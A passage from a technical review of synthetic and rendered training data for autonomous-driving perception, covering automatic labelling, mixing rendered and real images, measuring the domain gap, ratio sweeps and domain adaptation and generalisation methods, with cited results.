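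Missing labels seem to be the main problem. At the setting Griffin and colleagues recommend for general use, about 80% of the automatic boxes on BDD100K were correct, but they covered only a quarter of the objects. During training, an unlabelled cyclist counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore cyclists. Keeping only the most confident boxes makes this worse. Of the three confidence thresholds the researchers compared in detail, the strictest produced the most accurate labels and the worst detectors on every dataset. The researchers suggest more descriptive prompts could recover some of the missing classes.

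A newer labelling model has since done better in bad weather. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) used SAM 3, a foundation model that outlines the objects named in a prompt, to label about 155,000 real images. Fine-tuning on these labels raised a fast detector's mAP, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, from 34.2 to 50.2. Some of this gain may come from adapting to new cameras and roads, since the original detector had learned from general photographs. The researchers also avoided the problem of riders by merging them with pedestrians into one class, "person".

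SAM 3 itself scored only 56.1 on the same test images, and 26.8 on unlit highways. Gohari and colleagues did not train a detector on human labels for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using automatic labels. They had to label 750 test images by hand to measure these scores.

Foundation models can also turn labels that take little work to make into ones that normally take much more. *CLFTv2* (2026) used an earlier version of SAM to make pixel masks for a driving dataset that came only with 3D boxes. The masks distinguish vehicles, people, signs and background, a much simpler scheme than the 19 classes scored in Cityscapes.

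### Asking people about uncertain objects

A team can have people check some of the automatic labels. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) have a foundation model propose boxes and link those with similar contents. When a person identifies one box as a bus, the label spreads to similar boxes, weakening as the similarity falls. A person can also mark a box as a false detection, which spreads too. Each box ends up with a probability for every class.

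The program can then choose which box to ask about next. It might pick one that looks like both a bus and a truck, or one that resembles nothing labelled so far. Klees and colleagues found that asking only about ambiguous boxes could make the labels worse, because people's answers about such boxes are unreliable. Asking about a mixture of ambiguous and unfamiliar boxes gave the most accurate detections. They tested this on everyday photographs and looked up the answers in existing human annotations, so they did not measure how long people would take to answer.

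With human labels for 1% of the images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, one method trained a detector to an average precision of 40.5, compared with 40.9 when all the images had human labels. The gap was wider on street scenes, even with 10% of the images labelled. The same type of detector scored 27.9 on Cityscapes, compared with 33.7 with full human labels, and 32.6 on KITTI, compared with 65.7.

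The KITTI result depends on the test annotations as well as the method. When Klees and colleagues scored the detectors against newer, more complete annotations, detectors trained on the automatic labels did better than those trained on KITTI's original ones. On Cityscapes, detectors trained on human labels did better under both sets of annotations. The method can't recover an object that the foundation model never proposed, because people are asked only about the proposed boxes.

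Model-drafted labels change the break-even calculation even if a person has to check them, because each rendered image no longer saves 90 minutes of manual tracing. Suppose a model drafts each fine class map and a person needs 20 minutes to correct it. Replacing 2,000 such images then saves about 670 hours instead of 3,000. Subtracting the 500 hours of adaptation leaves a net saving of about 170 hours per project, so recovering the 4,000 hours spent on the city takes 24 projects instead of two. The 20 minutes is another illustrative figure, but a team can measure its own on a few dozen photographs before it commissions any 3D models.

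### Labels that still favour rendering

Rendering has the clearest advantage for labels that people could not produce even with more hours of annotation. The most obvious examples are optical flow and the hidden parts of objects. Dense depth is another, because a laser scanner measures real distances but leaves gaps between its points, and a network that fills those gaps can get the edge of a cyclist wrong without anyone noticing.

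Some events have no photographs to label. A team can't ask a child to run out from behind a parked van in front of a test car, but it can render the scene from many angles and in different light.

Automatic labelling with human checks is likely to be cheaper than rendering for boxes around visible vehicles in ordinary daylight, provided someone looks for missed riders and motorcycles. For fine class maps, either method could be cheaper, depending on how many projects share the virtual city and how long people take to correct a model's drafts. Unlit roads are the hardest case, because SAM 3 does poorly on them and a renderer's exact labels help only if its dark, grainy images are close enough to those from a real camera.

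## Training on rendered images and measuring the gap

A team can train on labelled rendered images alone, train on them first and then fine-tune on real photographs, or mix the two throughout training. The last two methods often differ by only a few points of accuracy, and a careless experiment can easily produce a difference of that size.

### Three training recipes

Training on rendered images alone requires no hand-labelled training photographs, and for a new class of object it may be the only option at first. The network fails where rendered images and photographs differ, because training doesn't discourage it from relying on features that only rendered images have. If every virtual car has spotless paint, the network may use the smooth surface to recognise cars and then miss a muddy one, and rendering more spotless cars won't fix this.

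Fine-tuning trains the network on rendered images first and photographs last, so the photographs have the most influence on the finished network. The network learns shapes and rare objects from the rendered images, then adjusts to real surfaces and cameras using the photographs. But the second stage can also erase useful things the network learned in the first. If the rendered images contain 2,000 wheelchair users and the photographs contain none, nothing in the second stage reinforces the network's ability to recognise them. If there are very few photographs, the network may also memorise them.

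The mixed recipe puts both kinds of image in every batch, the small group of images from which the training program calculates one update. The wheelchairs then keep appearing until the end. The engineer has to set the proportions deliberately, because drawing at random from 25,000 rendered images and 2,500 photographs puts an average of only 0.7 photographs in a batch of eight. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) draws from the two pools separately, which amounts to minimising

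L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_synthetic,

where each L on the right is the average penalty on one kind of image and α is the real share of each batch. With α = 0.5 and the pools above, each photograph comes up ten times as often as each rendered image. Mixing fails if the two kinds of image teach contradictory labels, or if the network spends much of its capacity on details that occur only in rendered images.

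In *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE*, Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues (2023) compared all three recipes using the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN. They used a quarter of their Cityscapes photographs as the real data, which made up half of each mixed batch. The table gives mAP on Cityscapes at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Sim 10k is a set of 10,000 video game images, and DriveSim is an internal NVIDIA dataset.

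| Rendered images | Rendered only | Real only | Fine-tuned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim 10k (cars only) | 41.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Synscapes (8 classes) | 19.2 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| DriveSim (3 classes) | 22.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.3 |

Models trained only on rendered images scored 15 to 23 points lower than models trained on photographs. Using both kinds of image raised the score in every case, although fine-tuning after DriveSim added only 0.2 points.

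Whether mixing or fine-tuning scores higher depends on other training choices. When Prabhu and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in the Synscapes experiment, mixing rose to 46.1 and overtook fine-tuning, which rose to 44.9. The same weighting raised the score for photographs alone from 34.2 to 40.0, slightly more than either mixing or fine-tuning had scored without it. A team that hasn't balanced its classes could therefore get a similar gain by reweighting them, without spending months on a virtual city.

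Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *How much real data do we actually need*, found that fine-tuning worked better than mixing. Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, pointed out that this result had no confidence intervals. They ran each method five times on 2,727 Cityscapes photographs and 25,000 Synscapes images. The average mAP was 37.1 (standard deviation 0.8) for fine-tuning and 38.4 (standard deviation 1.3) for mixing, and they found no significant difference.

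Mixing scored higher than fine-tuning for people, 37.8 to 35.2, a difference of about four standard errors, while the scores for cars were almost identical. Synscapes is crowded with people and Cityscapes has more cars, so fine-tuning may have erased some of what the network had learned about people.

### Four control runs

In this example with invented scores, a detector trained on rendered streets scores 45 on a company's own photographs. The company needs three more runs to find out how much of the shortfall comes from the graphics, all with the same network, classes, number of training images and number of updates.

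| Trained on | Tested on | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered streets | Other rendered streets | 80 |
| Rendered streets | Company photographs | 45 |
| Company photographs | Other company photographs | 70 |
| Another real dataset | Company photographs | 55 |

The score of 80 shows that the network can learn the task from the rendered images. If it were 30, the company should check the labels and the training for faults before blaming unrealistic graphics. The domain gap is the 25 points between 70 and 45, which are both scores on photographs from the same source. The drop from 80 to 45 does not measure the gap, because the photographs may be harder than the rendered streets.

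The other real dataset loses 15 points even though it contains no rendered images, because its streets, cameras and labelling rules are different. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, accordingly treat the step from synthetic to real images as one kind of domain shift, alongside changes in weather and surroundings.

The other 10 points are only a rough estimate of the loss caused by the graphics. The virtual streets may resemble the company's streets more closely than the other dataset does, as Synscapes resembles Cityscapes, which would make the loss from rendering look smaller than it is. Using two or three other real datasets gives a better estimate of the normal loss.

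Nowruzi and colleagues tested every pairing of six driving datasets, three real and three rendered, with 13,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. The networks trained on rendered images did very well on test images from their own source and poorly on all the others.

### The 2016 video game experiment

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson and colleagues did two of these four runs. They trained a car detector, Faster R-CNN, on rendered images and tested it on photographs, and also trained it on one real dataset and tested it on another. They captured the rendered images from Grand Theft Auto V once a second, in up to five kinds of weather at each position, and used the game's depth and object data to tighten its loose bounding boxes. The table gives the detector's average precision on 7,481 KITTI photographs at an overlap threshold of 0.7, for each of KITTI's three levels of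 difficulty.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 10,000 | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| Game | 50,000 | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| Game | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |

Training on the photographs gave better results than training on more than three times as many game images, and Johnson-Roberson and colleagues concluded that a single game image has less training value than a photograph. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 game images added almost 12 points in the moderate category, but the next 150,000 added only 2.5. Training for longer on the 50,000 images lowered the score, so longer training alone does not explain the gain from the largest set.

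The larger game sets beat Cityscapes at every level, but this is weaker evidence for replacing photographs than it looks, partly because the Cityscapes boxes were loose. All the networks also started from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, so even the "simulation only" detectors had been trained partly on real images. The researchers did not train a detector on KITTI itself, so the experiment doesn't show how far the game images fell short of KITTI photographs. They also did not try mixing the two kinds of image or fine-tuning.

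### Appearance, content, sensor and label rules

The control runs give the size of the gap but not its causes. Prabhu and colleagues divide it into appearance and content. In probability notation, a labelled object in an image follows

p(x, B, C) = p(C) · p(B | C) · p(x | B, C),

where C is the object's class, B its box and x the image. The content gap is a difference in either of the first two factors, which describe how often each class occurs and how large its boxes are and where they lie. The appearance gap is a difference in the last factor, which describes how an object of a given class, size and position looks. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) makes a similar division, with the number and pose of objects under content, and texture, colour and lighting under appearance.

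Separating the sensor from the rest of appearance helps because a team can improve its simulated camera without changing the virtual street. Label rules also need their own category because they change what B and C mean.

| Part of the gap | Example | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Car paint is too clean | Render the same scenes with other materials or light |
| Scene content | Too few parked cars | Keep the renderer and change the scenes |
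| Sensor | No grain or motion blur | Render with and without the simulated camera, or film one route with two cameras |
| Label rules | Windscreens do not count as "car" | Have people label some rendered images by the real dataset's rules |

In each case the team should change only one part and test on the same photographs. Training and testing on images from the same renderer exposes none of the four, because both sets have the same flaws. Training on one real dataset and testing on another combines the effects of content, sensor and label rules, but rules out unrealistic graphics as a cause.

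Label rules are worth checking first because they take the least work to fix. In *Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of segmentation network on each of two datasets from Grand Theft Auto V and tested it on Cityscapes. The network scored an IoU of 77.8 for cars when trained on the *Playing for Data* images, but only 41.2 with those from *Playing for Benchmarks*, whose car labels exclude the windows. The windows can't fully explain the drop, because the score for roads also fell, from 80.5 to 36.9.

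Saleh and colleagues also measured the difference in appearance more directly, by training a classifier to tell virtual objects from real ones. It was right 70.0% of the time when given only the objects' outlines and 95.1% when also given their surfaces, compared with about 50% for guessing. They suspect that the classifier could identify some objects from outlines alone because people had drawn the outlines of the real objects by hand, in which case it was partly detecting a difference in labelling.

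A visible difference doesn't necessarily do much harm. When the researchers trained a network to name virtual objects from their outlines, its accuracy was 89.2% on virtual objects and 81.0% on real ones. With surfaces included, the figures were 94.2% and 83.7%. Including surfaces widened the gap in accuracy by about two points, but it also raised accuracy on real objects by 2.7 points.

A team can address differences in scene content by changing the weight of each object instead of rendering new streets. Prabhu and colleagues gave more weight to rendered objects whose size and position were common in Cityscapes, as part of a larger adaptation method, and gained 1.9 points.

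### Adding rendered images to camera and lidar data

Özeren and Bhowmick (2025) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks* that adding rendered data helped with camera images but not always with lidar scans. Both researchers work for BIT Technology Solutions, which produced the rendered data. They trained the detector YOLOv7 from scratch to find cars and pedestrians, using 6,000 images each from KITTI, BDD100K and their own simulator.

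Training on rendered images alone gave poor results on KITTI. Adding 2,000, 4,000 and then 6,000 rendered images to the KITTI photographs raised the score on held-out KITTI images at each step. Adding 6,000 to the BDD100K photographs also gave the best result on BDD100K. The detector trained only on rendered images did slightly better on BDD100K than the one trained on KITTI. Photographs taken mostly in clear daytime weather in one German city were evidently no better than rendered images for training a detector to work on varied American streets.

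For 3D detection, Özeren and Bhowmick trained a network called SECOND on 4,000 lidar scans each from KITTI, the German dataset A2D2 and the simulator. Adding simulated scans to a real dataset lowered the score on held-out scans from that dataset, which they attribute to the distinct patterns in each dataset's scans. Simulated scans did improve the A2D2 detector's score on KITTI, so they may help a network cope with an unfamiliar sensor. Özeren and Bhowmick nevertheless conclude that the benefit is the same in 2D and 3D, which doesn't fit the results for a detector used with the sensor it was trained on.

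The gains with camera images need another control. Each detector passed over its training images 50 times, so doubling the number of images also doubled the number of updates. BDD100K has 100,000 images, enough to train another detector on 12,000 photographs and test whether the rendered images helped as much as additional photographs would have.

### The July 2026 study of rural Chinese roads

Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, compared different amounts of rendered data on roads that the standard datasets hardly cover. They filmed about 85 kilometres of road in Weishi County, Henan, with a smartphone on the dashboard, and labelled 14 classes, including electric tricycles and roadside stalls. They trained 13 detectors on each of three mixes, which combined 4,200 photographs with 0, 2,100 or 4,200 images rendered in Unreal Engine,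 and tested them on 517 other photographs. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for the five largest detectors and the average of all 13.

| Detector | Real only | 1 real : 0.5 rendered | 1 real : 1 rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 71.4 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| YOLO26m | 70.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| YOLOv5mu | 74.7 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
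| Average of all 13 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |

The highest score in the study came from training on two photographs for every rendered image, which Zhu and colleagues conclude is the best ratio. But that mixture improved only five of the 13 detectors, made seven worse and left one unchanged, and the average score fell by half a point. The evidence against equal parts is stronger, since 12 of the 13 detectors did worse with that mixture than with photographs alone.

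Even the 2.5-point gain for YOLO11m is uncertain. If single runs vary as much as they did for Burdorf and colleagues, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues also trained the real-only detectors on a laptop and the others on a server, and they mention that batch sizes could differ between the two machines. They consider this harmless, but batch size can affect accuracy, and it may have changed along with the ratio.

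### Why the best ratios disagree

The same ratio of synthetic to real images can describe two different experiments. Suppose a team has 1,000 photographs and wants four synthetic images for every real one. It can replace 800 photographs with synthetic images, keeping the total at 1,000, or it can keep all the photographs and add 4,000 synthetic images. The first experiment removes real data, so the synthetic images have to make up for that loss before they can show any benefit.

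Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, tested both replacing real drone images with rendered ones and adding rendered images to the real set. When they kept the total at 10,756 images, no mixture beat real images alone, although replacing half of the real images lowered the score of the detector RF-DETR by only 1.7 points. Adding all their synthetic images to the full real set raised YOLOv11's score from 71.4 to 76.3 but lowered RF-DETR's from 73.1 to 69.8. The best proportion therefore depends on both the network and the experiment.

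The 8:2 ratio that Zhu and colleagues cite comes from a study of construction sites. In *Experimental Study on Using Synthetic Images as a Portion of Training Dataset*, Kim, Wang and Yu (2024) pasted cut-out scaffolding onto site photographs and trained YOLOv5 to detect it. Eight parts synthetic to two parts real gave an mAP of about 89, better than equal parts. Training on real images alone gave 98.9. The result is useful if labelled photographs are scarce, but because the study tried only two mixtures, it doesn't show that accuracy peaks at 8:2.

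Researchers also mean different things by "best". Burdorf and colleagues looked for the mixture that needed the fewest photographs to match a detector trained on all 2,727. For each ratio, they fitted the curve

1 − mAP = 10^β · N^γ,

where N is the total number of training images and β and γ are fitted constants. The table shows where the Synscapes mixtures reach the real-only score.

| Real share | Total images needed | Photographs among them |
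|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,166 | 908 |
| 10% | 7,783 | 778 |
| 20% | 5,685 | 1,137 |
| 50% | 2,427 | 1,214 |
| 100% | 2,727 | 2,727 |

A mixture with 10% real images needs the fewest photographs, about 70% fewer than training on real images alone. An equal mixture of real and rendered images needs the fewest images overall, so it would be the better choice if training time cost more than labelling. Neither mixture is necessarily the one with the highest possible accuracy.

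The saving also depends on the class of object. By the same method, matching the score from training on photographs alone took as little as 20% of the photographs for people, but at least 64% for cars. Even the 64% is an extrapolation, because it requires about 33,000 rendered images and Synscapes has only 25,000. Rendered cars add less because Cityscapes already contains plenty of cars.

Equal percentages of real and synthetic images can mean different numbers of each. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of warehouse pallets, "10% real and 10% synthetic" means 16 real images and 50 synthetic ones, because each percentage refers to a separate pool.

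*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compared seven mixtures of real and synthetic training data for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Accuracy on entirely real test data rose roughly in a straight line with the real share of the training data. But the validation set was 47% synthetic, and choosing a ratio on such a set partly favors detectors that do well in the simulator.

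### Running a ratio sweep

Because published ratios transfer poorly, a team has to find its own. Suppose it has 4,000 labelled photographs, 40 from each of 100 drives. It should first divide the drives by location, with perhaps 60 for training, 15 for validation and 25 for testing, which leaves 2,400 photographs for training. Dividing single frames at random would put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

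The team uses the validation photographs to choose the ratio, the training settings and when to stop training. It must not use the test photographs for these decisions or for choosing which streets to render next. It also should not build virtual copies of the test streets or restyle test photographs for training. For this reason, Li and colleagues removed all altered versions of their 1,320 test images from the training pool.

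The sweep can use sets of 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 photographs, with 0, 0.5, 1, 4 and 9 times as many rendered images added to each set. That makes 20 combinations, or 60 runs with three repeats of each. Every run should use the same network, number of updates and method of balancing the classes. Because the number of updates is fixed, the network trains on each image in a small set more times, so the team should keep the version of each network that did best on the validation photographs.

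This grid covers both kinds of experiment. Comparing 1,200 photographs with and without 1,200 rendered images measures the effect of adding rendered images. The effect of replacing photographs comes from comparing 2,400 photographs with 1,200 of each kind, which shows whether the rendered images improve accuracy as much as the same number of extra photographs. The grid also gives the number of photographs saved at equal accuracy, which the team needs for its break-even calculation.

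The winner of such a sweep will look better than it is. If all 20 combinations were equally good and their average scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be about 1.9 points above the true value. The team should therefore use the validation photographs to choose the winner, then run only that combination and the real-only baseline once each on the test set.

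A team testing new rendered images should train its own baseline instead of relying on a published score. Saleh and colleagues repeated a published experiment with the same type of network and the same game images, and scored a mean IoU of 31.3, compared with 21.9 in the original. The score for roads alone rose from 29.8 to 80.5. A team that compared its new images with the published figure could have credited the images with a gain that came from a better training run.

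### Classes that fail behind a good average

In the rural study, RT-DETR-L averaged 69.2 across 14 classes with the half-part mixture, but scored only 2.4 for railings. Without railings its average would be 74.4, so near-total failure on one class lowered the average by only about five points. Zhu and colleagues report scores by class only for this mixture, so it is unclear whether the rendered images caused the failure.

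The railing scores also determined which detector ranked first. YOLO11m beat YOLOv5mu overall, 75.8 to 74.3, but YOLOv5mu was slightly ahead across the other 13 classes. On railings, YOLO11m scored 47.0 and YOLOv5mu scored 21.1. Railings were uncommon in the test photographs, so the study's headline result depended on a small number of objects.

Saleh and colleagues trained a segmentation network on game images and tested it on Cityscapes. It did well on roads and cars but scored 5.1 for riders, 1.2 for trains and 0.0 for bicycles. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 54.8 for bicycles. The researchers then added 61,305 training images from a simple virtual city filled with the missing kinds of object. Motorcycles rose from 5.3 to 24.2 and bicycles from 0.0 to 7.3, but trucks fell from 23.0 to 14.3 and roads from 80.5 to 66.2. The mean rose by only 1.5 points, so it does not show how much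 the individual scores changed.

The choice of rendered dataset can determine which class benefits. Nowruzi and colleagues trained a detector on 10% of a combined KITTI and Cityscapes training set. Its recall for people, averaged over strict and lenient overlap thresholds, was 8.5%. Mixing in images from Synscapes, which has about 11 people per image, raised this to 16.6%, higher than the 12.1% the detector reached with all the photographs. Mixing in images from CARLA, which had few pedestrian models, lowered it to 6.0%. Recall for cars fell slightly in both cases.

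The test set may contain too few rare objects to show a difference. If it contains 20 wheelchair users and the network finds 16, its recall is 80% with a standard error of about nine points, so a five-point improvement would be too small to detect. Even finding all 20 would be weak evidence, because a network that misses one wheelchair user in eight would still do so about 7% of the time. The team should collect extra photographs of wheelchair users for testing before it renders thousands more images for training. It should also set a minimum recall for each safety-critical class before the sweep begins, and reject any mixture that falls below it, even if the average is good.

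## Narrowing the gap between rendered and real images

A team can try to close a measured domain gap without rebuilding its virtual city. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled photographs of the streets where the car will drive to the training data, and any test car can record them. Domain generalisation uses no such photographs, but varies the look of the rendered images to prepare the network for streets it has never seen. A team can also use a neural network to make its renders look more like photographs, or start from a foundation model already trained on millions of real images.

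Researchers usually compare these methods by training on the Grand Theft Auto V images from *Playing for Data*. Some test on Cityscapes alone, and others report an average over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because networks trained on the game nearly always do worst on BDD100K, which lowers the average.

### Adversarial alignment

A perception network first converts an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each region. Its final layers, if trained on rendered cars, may not recognise a photographed car whose features are very different.

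Adversarial alignment tries to remove that difference with a second, smaller network called a discriminator. The program passes a labelled render and an unlabelled photograph through the perception network, and the discriminator guesses from the features which is which. The discriminator trains to guess better. Meanwhile, the layers that produce the features train to minimise

L = L_task − λ · L_domain,

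where L_task is the ordinary penalty on the labelled render, L_domain is the discriminator's penalty for wrong guesses, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, these layers are rewarded when the discriminator fails. If training goes well, the discriminator ends up guessing at random.

That outcome doesn't guarantee correct labels, though. The features of real buses could line up with those of rendered trucks, and the discriminator still couldn't tell real images from rendered ones. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*, make this objection to methods that align all features at once. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a further problem for detectors. Objects fill only a small part of most images, so the alignment is mostly between backgrounds. One study found that this alignment helped detectors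 only a little.

The scores for single classes support this. Fan and colleagues list results on Cityscapes for DeepLab-v2, a segmentation network built on the older ResNet-101. Trained on the game images without adaptation, it had a mean IoU of 37.1. Two well-known adversarial methods raised this to 42.4 and 45.5. With the better one, ADVENT, the score for roads rose from 53.8 to 89.4 and the score for cars from 44.1 to 84.8. These two classes account for almost half of the total gain. The score for people fell from 59.4 to 58.7 and the score for riders from 35.3 to 30.5.

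### Self-training with a slow teacher

Self-training gives the photographs labels, but a network supplies them. The program keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher predicts a class for every pixel of an unlabelled photograph, and the program keeps only the predictions in which the teacher is very confident. The student then trains on rendered images with their exact labels and on photographs with the teacher's labels. Many methods also paste parts of the rendered images into the photographs. After each update of the student, the program moves the teacher slightly towards it:

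φ ← α · φ + (1 − α) · θ,

where φ stands for the teacher's weights and θ for the student's. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use α = 0.99. If one weight is 0.500 in the teacher and 0.600 in the student, the teacher's becomes 0.501. At that rate, the teacher needs about 69 updates to move halfway to a student that stands still, so one bad batch of images hardly changes the labels it gives.

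Their confidence threshold is 0.968. If the teacher gives a pixel on a cyclist's sleeve a probability of 0.98 for "rider", the student trains on that label. At 0.90, the program ignores the pixel. The student therefore learns mostly from the parts of the photographs that the teacher already labels with high confidence.

A high threshold can't filter out the teacher's confident mistakes. Suppose the teacher was trained on a virtual city without trams and labels a real tram "bus" with a probability of 0.99. The student learns the error, the teacher's weights follow the student's, and the teacher gives the next tram the same label with even more confidence. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Something similar may have happened when Fan and colleagues added a round of self-training to their method. The mean IoU rose from 53.1 to 54.4, but the score for trains fell from 10.8 to 0.2 and the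 score for riders from 38.2 to 35.0.

Cheon and colleagues used two foundation models to improve the teacher's labels. SAM, the outlining model, divides each photograph into regions. If all the pixels in a region that pass a stricter confidence test have the same class, the whole region gets that class, including the pixels the teacher was unsure about. If their classes differ, the program keeps the original labels. DINOv3 supplies a fixed reference point for each class, the average of its features for that class in the rendered images. Training pulls the student's features towards these points, which don't drift when the teacher makes mistakes. In the team's own runs, the reference points raised a strong earlier method from 75.2 to 76.2, and the SAM regions raised it to 77.4.

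### Adapted scores on Cityscapes

The table gives mean IoU on Cityscapes for networks trained on labelled game images and, except in the first row, on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. The DeepLab-v2 results come from the comparison by Fan and colleagues, and the others from Cheon and colleagues. The name DAFormer refers both to a newer network, built on the same kind of transformer as SegFormer, and to the adaptation method published with it.

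| Network | Adaptation method | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v2 | None | 37.1 |
| DeepLab-v2 | ADVENT (adversarial) | 45.5 |
| DeepLab-v2 | DACS (self-training with pasted images) | 52.1 |
| DeepLab-v2 | CACP (self-training with corrected labels) | 62.6 |
| DAFormer | DAFormer | 68.3 |
| DAFormer | HRDA | 73.8 |
| DAFormer | MIC | 75.9 |
| DAFormer | Cheon and colleagues' method | 77.4 |

CACP has the best result in the comparison by Fan and colleagues. Their own method scored 54.4, below five of the methods they list, although they describe it in their abstract as consistently better than recent ones.

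Part of the rise from 37.1 to 77.4 comes from a change of network rather than from adaptation. When Cheon and colleagues ran MIC with both networks, it scored 63.5 with DeepLab-v2 and 75.2 with DAFormer, a difference of almost 12 points. The fairest measure of adaptation is the 25.5-point rise from 37.1 to 62.6, where the type of network stayed the same. Still, 77.4 is close to the 78.5 that SegFormer scored in Silva and colleagues' experiments after training on labelled Cityscapes photographs, though the set-ups differ.

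Even the baseline varies between studies. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, trained the same type of network on images from the same game, and it scored 28.7 on Cityscapes without adaptation. Gains reported over different baselines are therefore not directly comparable.

### Varying style

Domain adaptation prepares a network for one set of streets. A company that plans to drive in 50 cities may prefer a network that can handle unfamiliar streets. Domain generalisation aims for this by changing the look of the training images while leaving their contents in place. The domain randomisation described earlier also scattered the objects.

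Eisenhardt and colleagues repainted the game images in the styles of paintings. Their program passes the game image and a painting through a network and compares the features channel by channel. It then gives each channel of the game image the painting's average and spread:

x′ = σ_style · (x − μ_image) / σ_image + μ_style,

where μ is a channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. For example, if a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the game image, and 10 and 1 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 1 · (6 − 4) / 2 + 10 = 11. A decoder turns the new features back into an image. The value was one standard deviation above the mean and still is, which is why the street's layout mostly survives.

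The team used 10,000 paintings, compared with 8 or 15 in earlier studies, and made several versions of each image. During training, 80% of the images were repainted and 20% were originals, and the program also randomly changed their brightness and colours. With a ResNet-101 network, the average over the three real datasets rose from 30.5 to 41.4.

Adding more paintings helped more than repainting each image several times in a few styles. Whether the paintings had simple or intricate textures made no difference. Surprisingly, paintings worked better than styles taken from the real test datasets. One explanation is that a network trained on cars with thousands of unrealistic textures has to recognize them by shape.

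Before setting up such a system, a team should try random changes of brightness and colour, which take almost no effort. In one of Eisenhardt and colleagues' comparisons, with a ResNet-50 network, these changes alone raised the average from 31.5 to 37.9, while the full recipe raised it to 40.7. About 70% of the gain therefore required no paintings. With a small transformer, however, colour changes produced only about a quarter of the gain.

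Altered images can also be used to train a network to make consistent predictions. Jeon, Hong and Byun (2025), in *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, alter each rendered image with strong colour changes, blur and noise. They penalise the network during training whenever its predictions for the original and altered versions differ.

### Varying frequencies

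A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the frame to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The phases carry most of the information about where edges are, while the amplitudes relate more to contrast, texture and colour.

A program can therefore change an image's appearance by mixing its amplitudes with those of another image and keeping its phases:

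A_new = (1 − λ) · A₁ + λ · A₂.

With λ = 0.5, a wave with amplitude 10 in the render and 4 in the other image gets an amplitude of 7. The program then reverses the transform. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a version for object detection in which the unchanged phases keep objects in place, so the original boxes still fit.

PASTA, another method of this type, needs no second image. It changes the amplitudes at random, altering fine waves more than broad ones. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of more than 40 methods, reports that PASTA with ResNet-101 averaged 45.4 over the three real datasets.

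Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that several competing methods borrow styles from real photographs. Borrowing styles is sensible in practice, but it undermines comparisons with methods that use only rendered images, and it avoids the problem that domain generalisation is meant to solve. None of these methods changes the scene's contents, so they can't close the part of the gap caused by differences in content.

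### Restyling renders

A restyling network makes a rendered street look like a photograph while allowing the original scene's labels to be reused. Early examples include Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement and CARLA2Real, both named in *DriveCtrl* (2026).

Photographs that exactly match the rendered streets rarely exist, so many restyling networks learn from two unrelated collections of images. A discriminator scores how real each restyled image looks, and the restyling network can raise that score by changing the contents of the image as well as its style. If the photographs have trees along the top of the frame and the renders have empty sky, painting leaves onto the sky makes the images more convincing, but those pixels are still labeled "sky". Researchers call this semantic flipping.

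Newer systems give the restyler more information about the scene. To restyle CARLA videos, Lu and colleagues supply five maps from the renderer: the distance of each surface, the direction it faces, its base colour, how metallic it is and how rough. These maps guide a video diffusion model, which turns random noise into video in many small steps, and a text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

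The system first learns to follow the maps by training on synthetic videos, whose maps are exact. It then learns the look of real driving videos, whose maps come from another network and contain errors. In this second stage, the researchers freeze the parts that learned to read the maps, so the errors can't degrade them.

Simpler versions made errors that would make some labels false. When the team trained on synthetic and real videos in a single stage, the network sometimes drew the front of a car where its rear should have been. A 2D box labelled "car" would still be correct, but the orientation of a 3D box would be wrong. This version also distorted road markings, which would make lane labels false. A rival system that received only the edges in each image added objects that were not in the scene.

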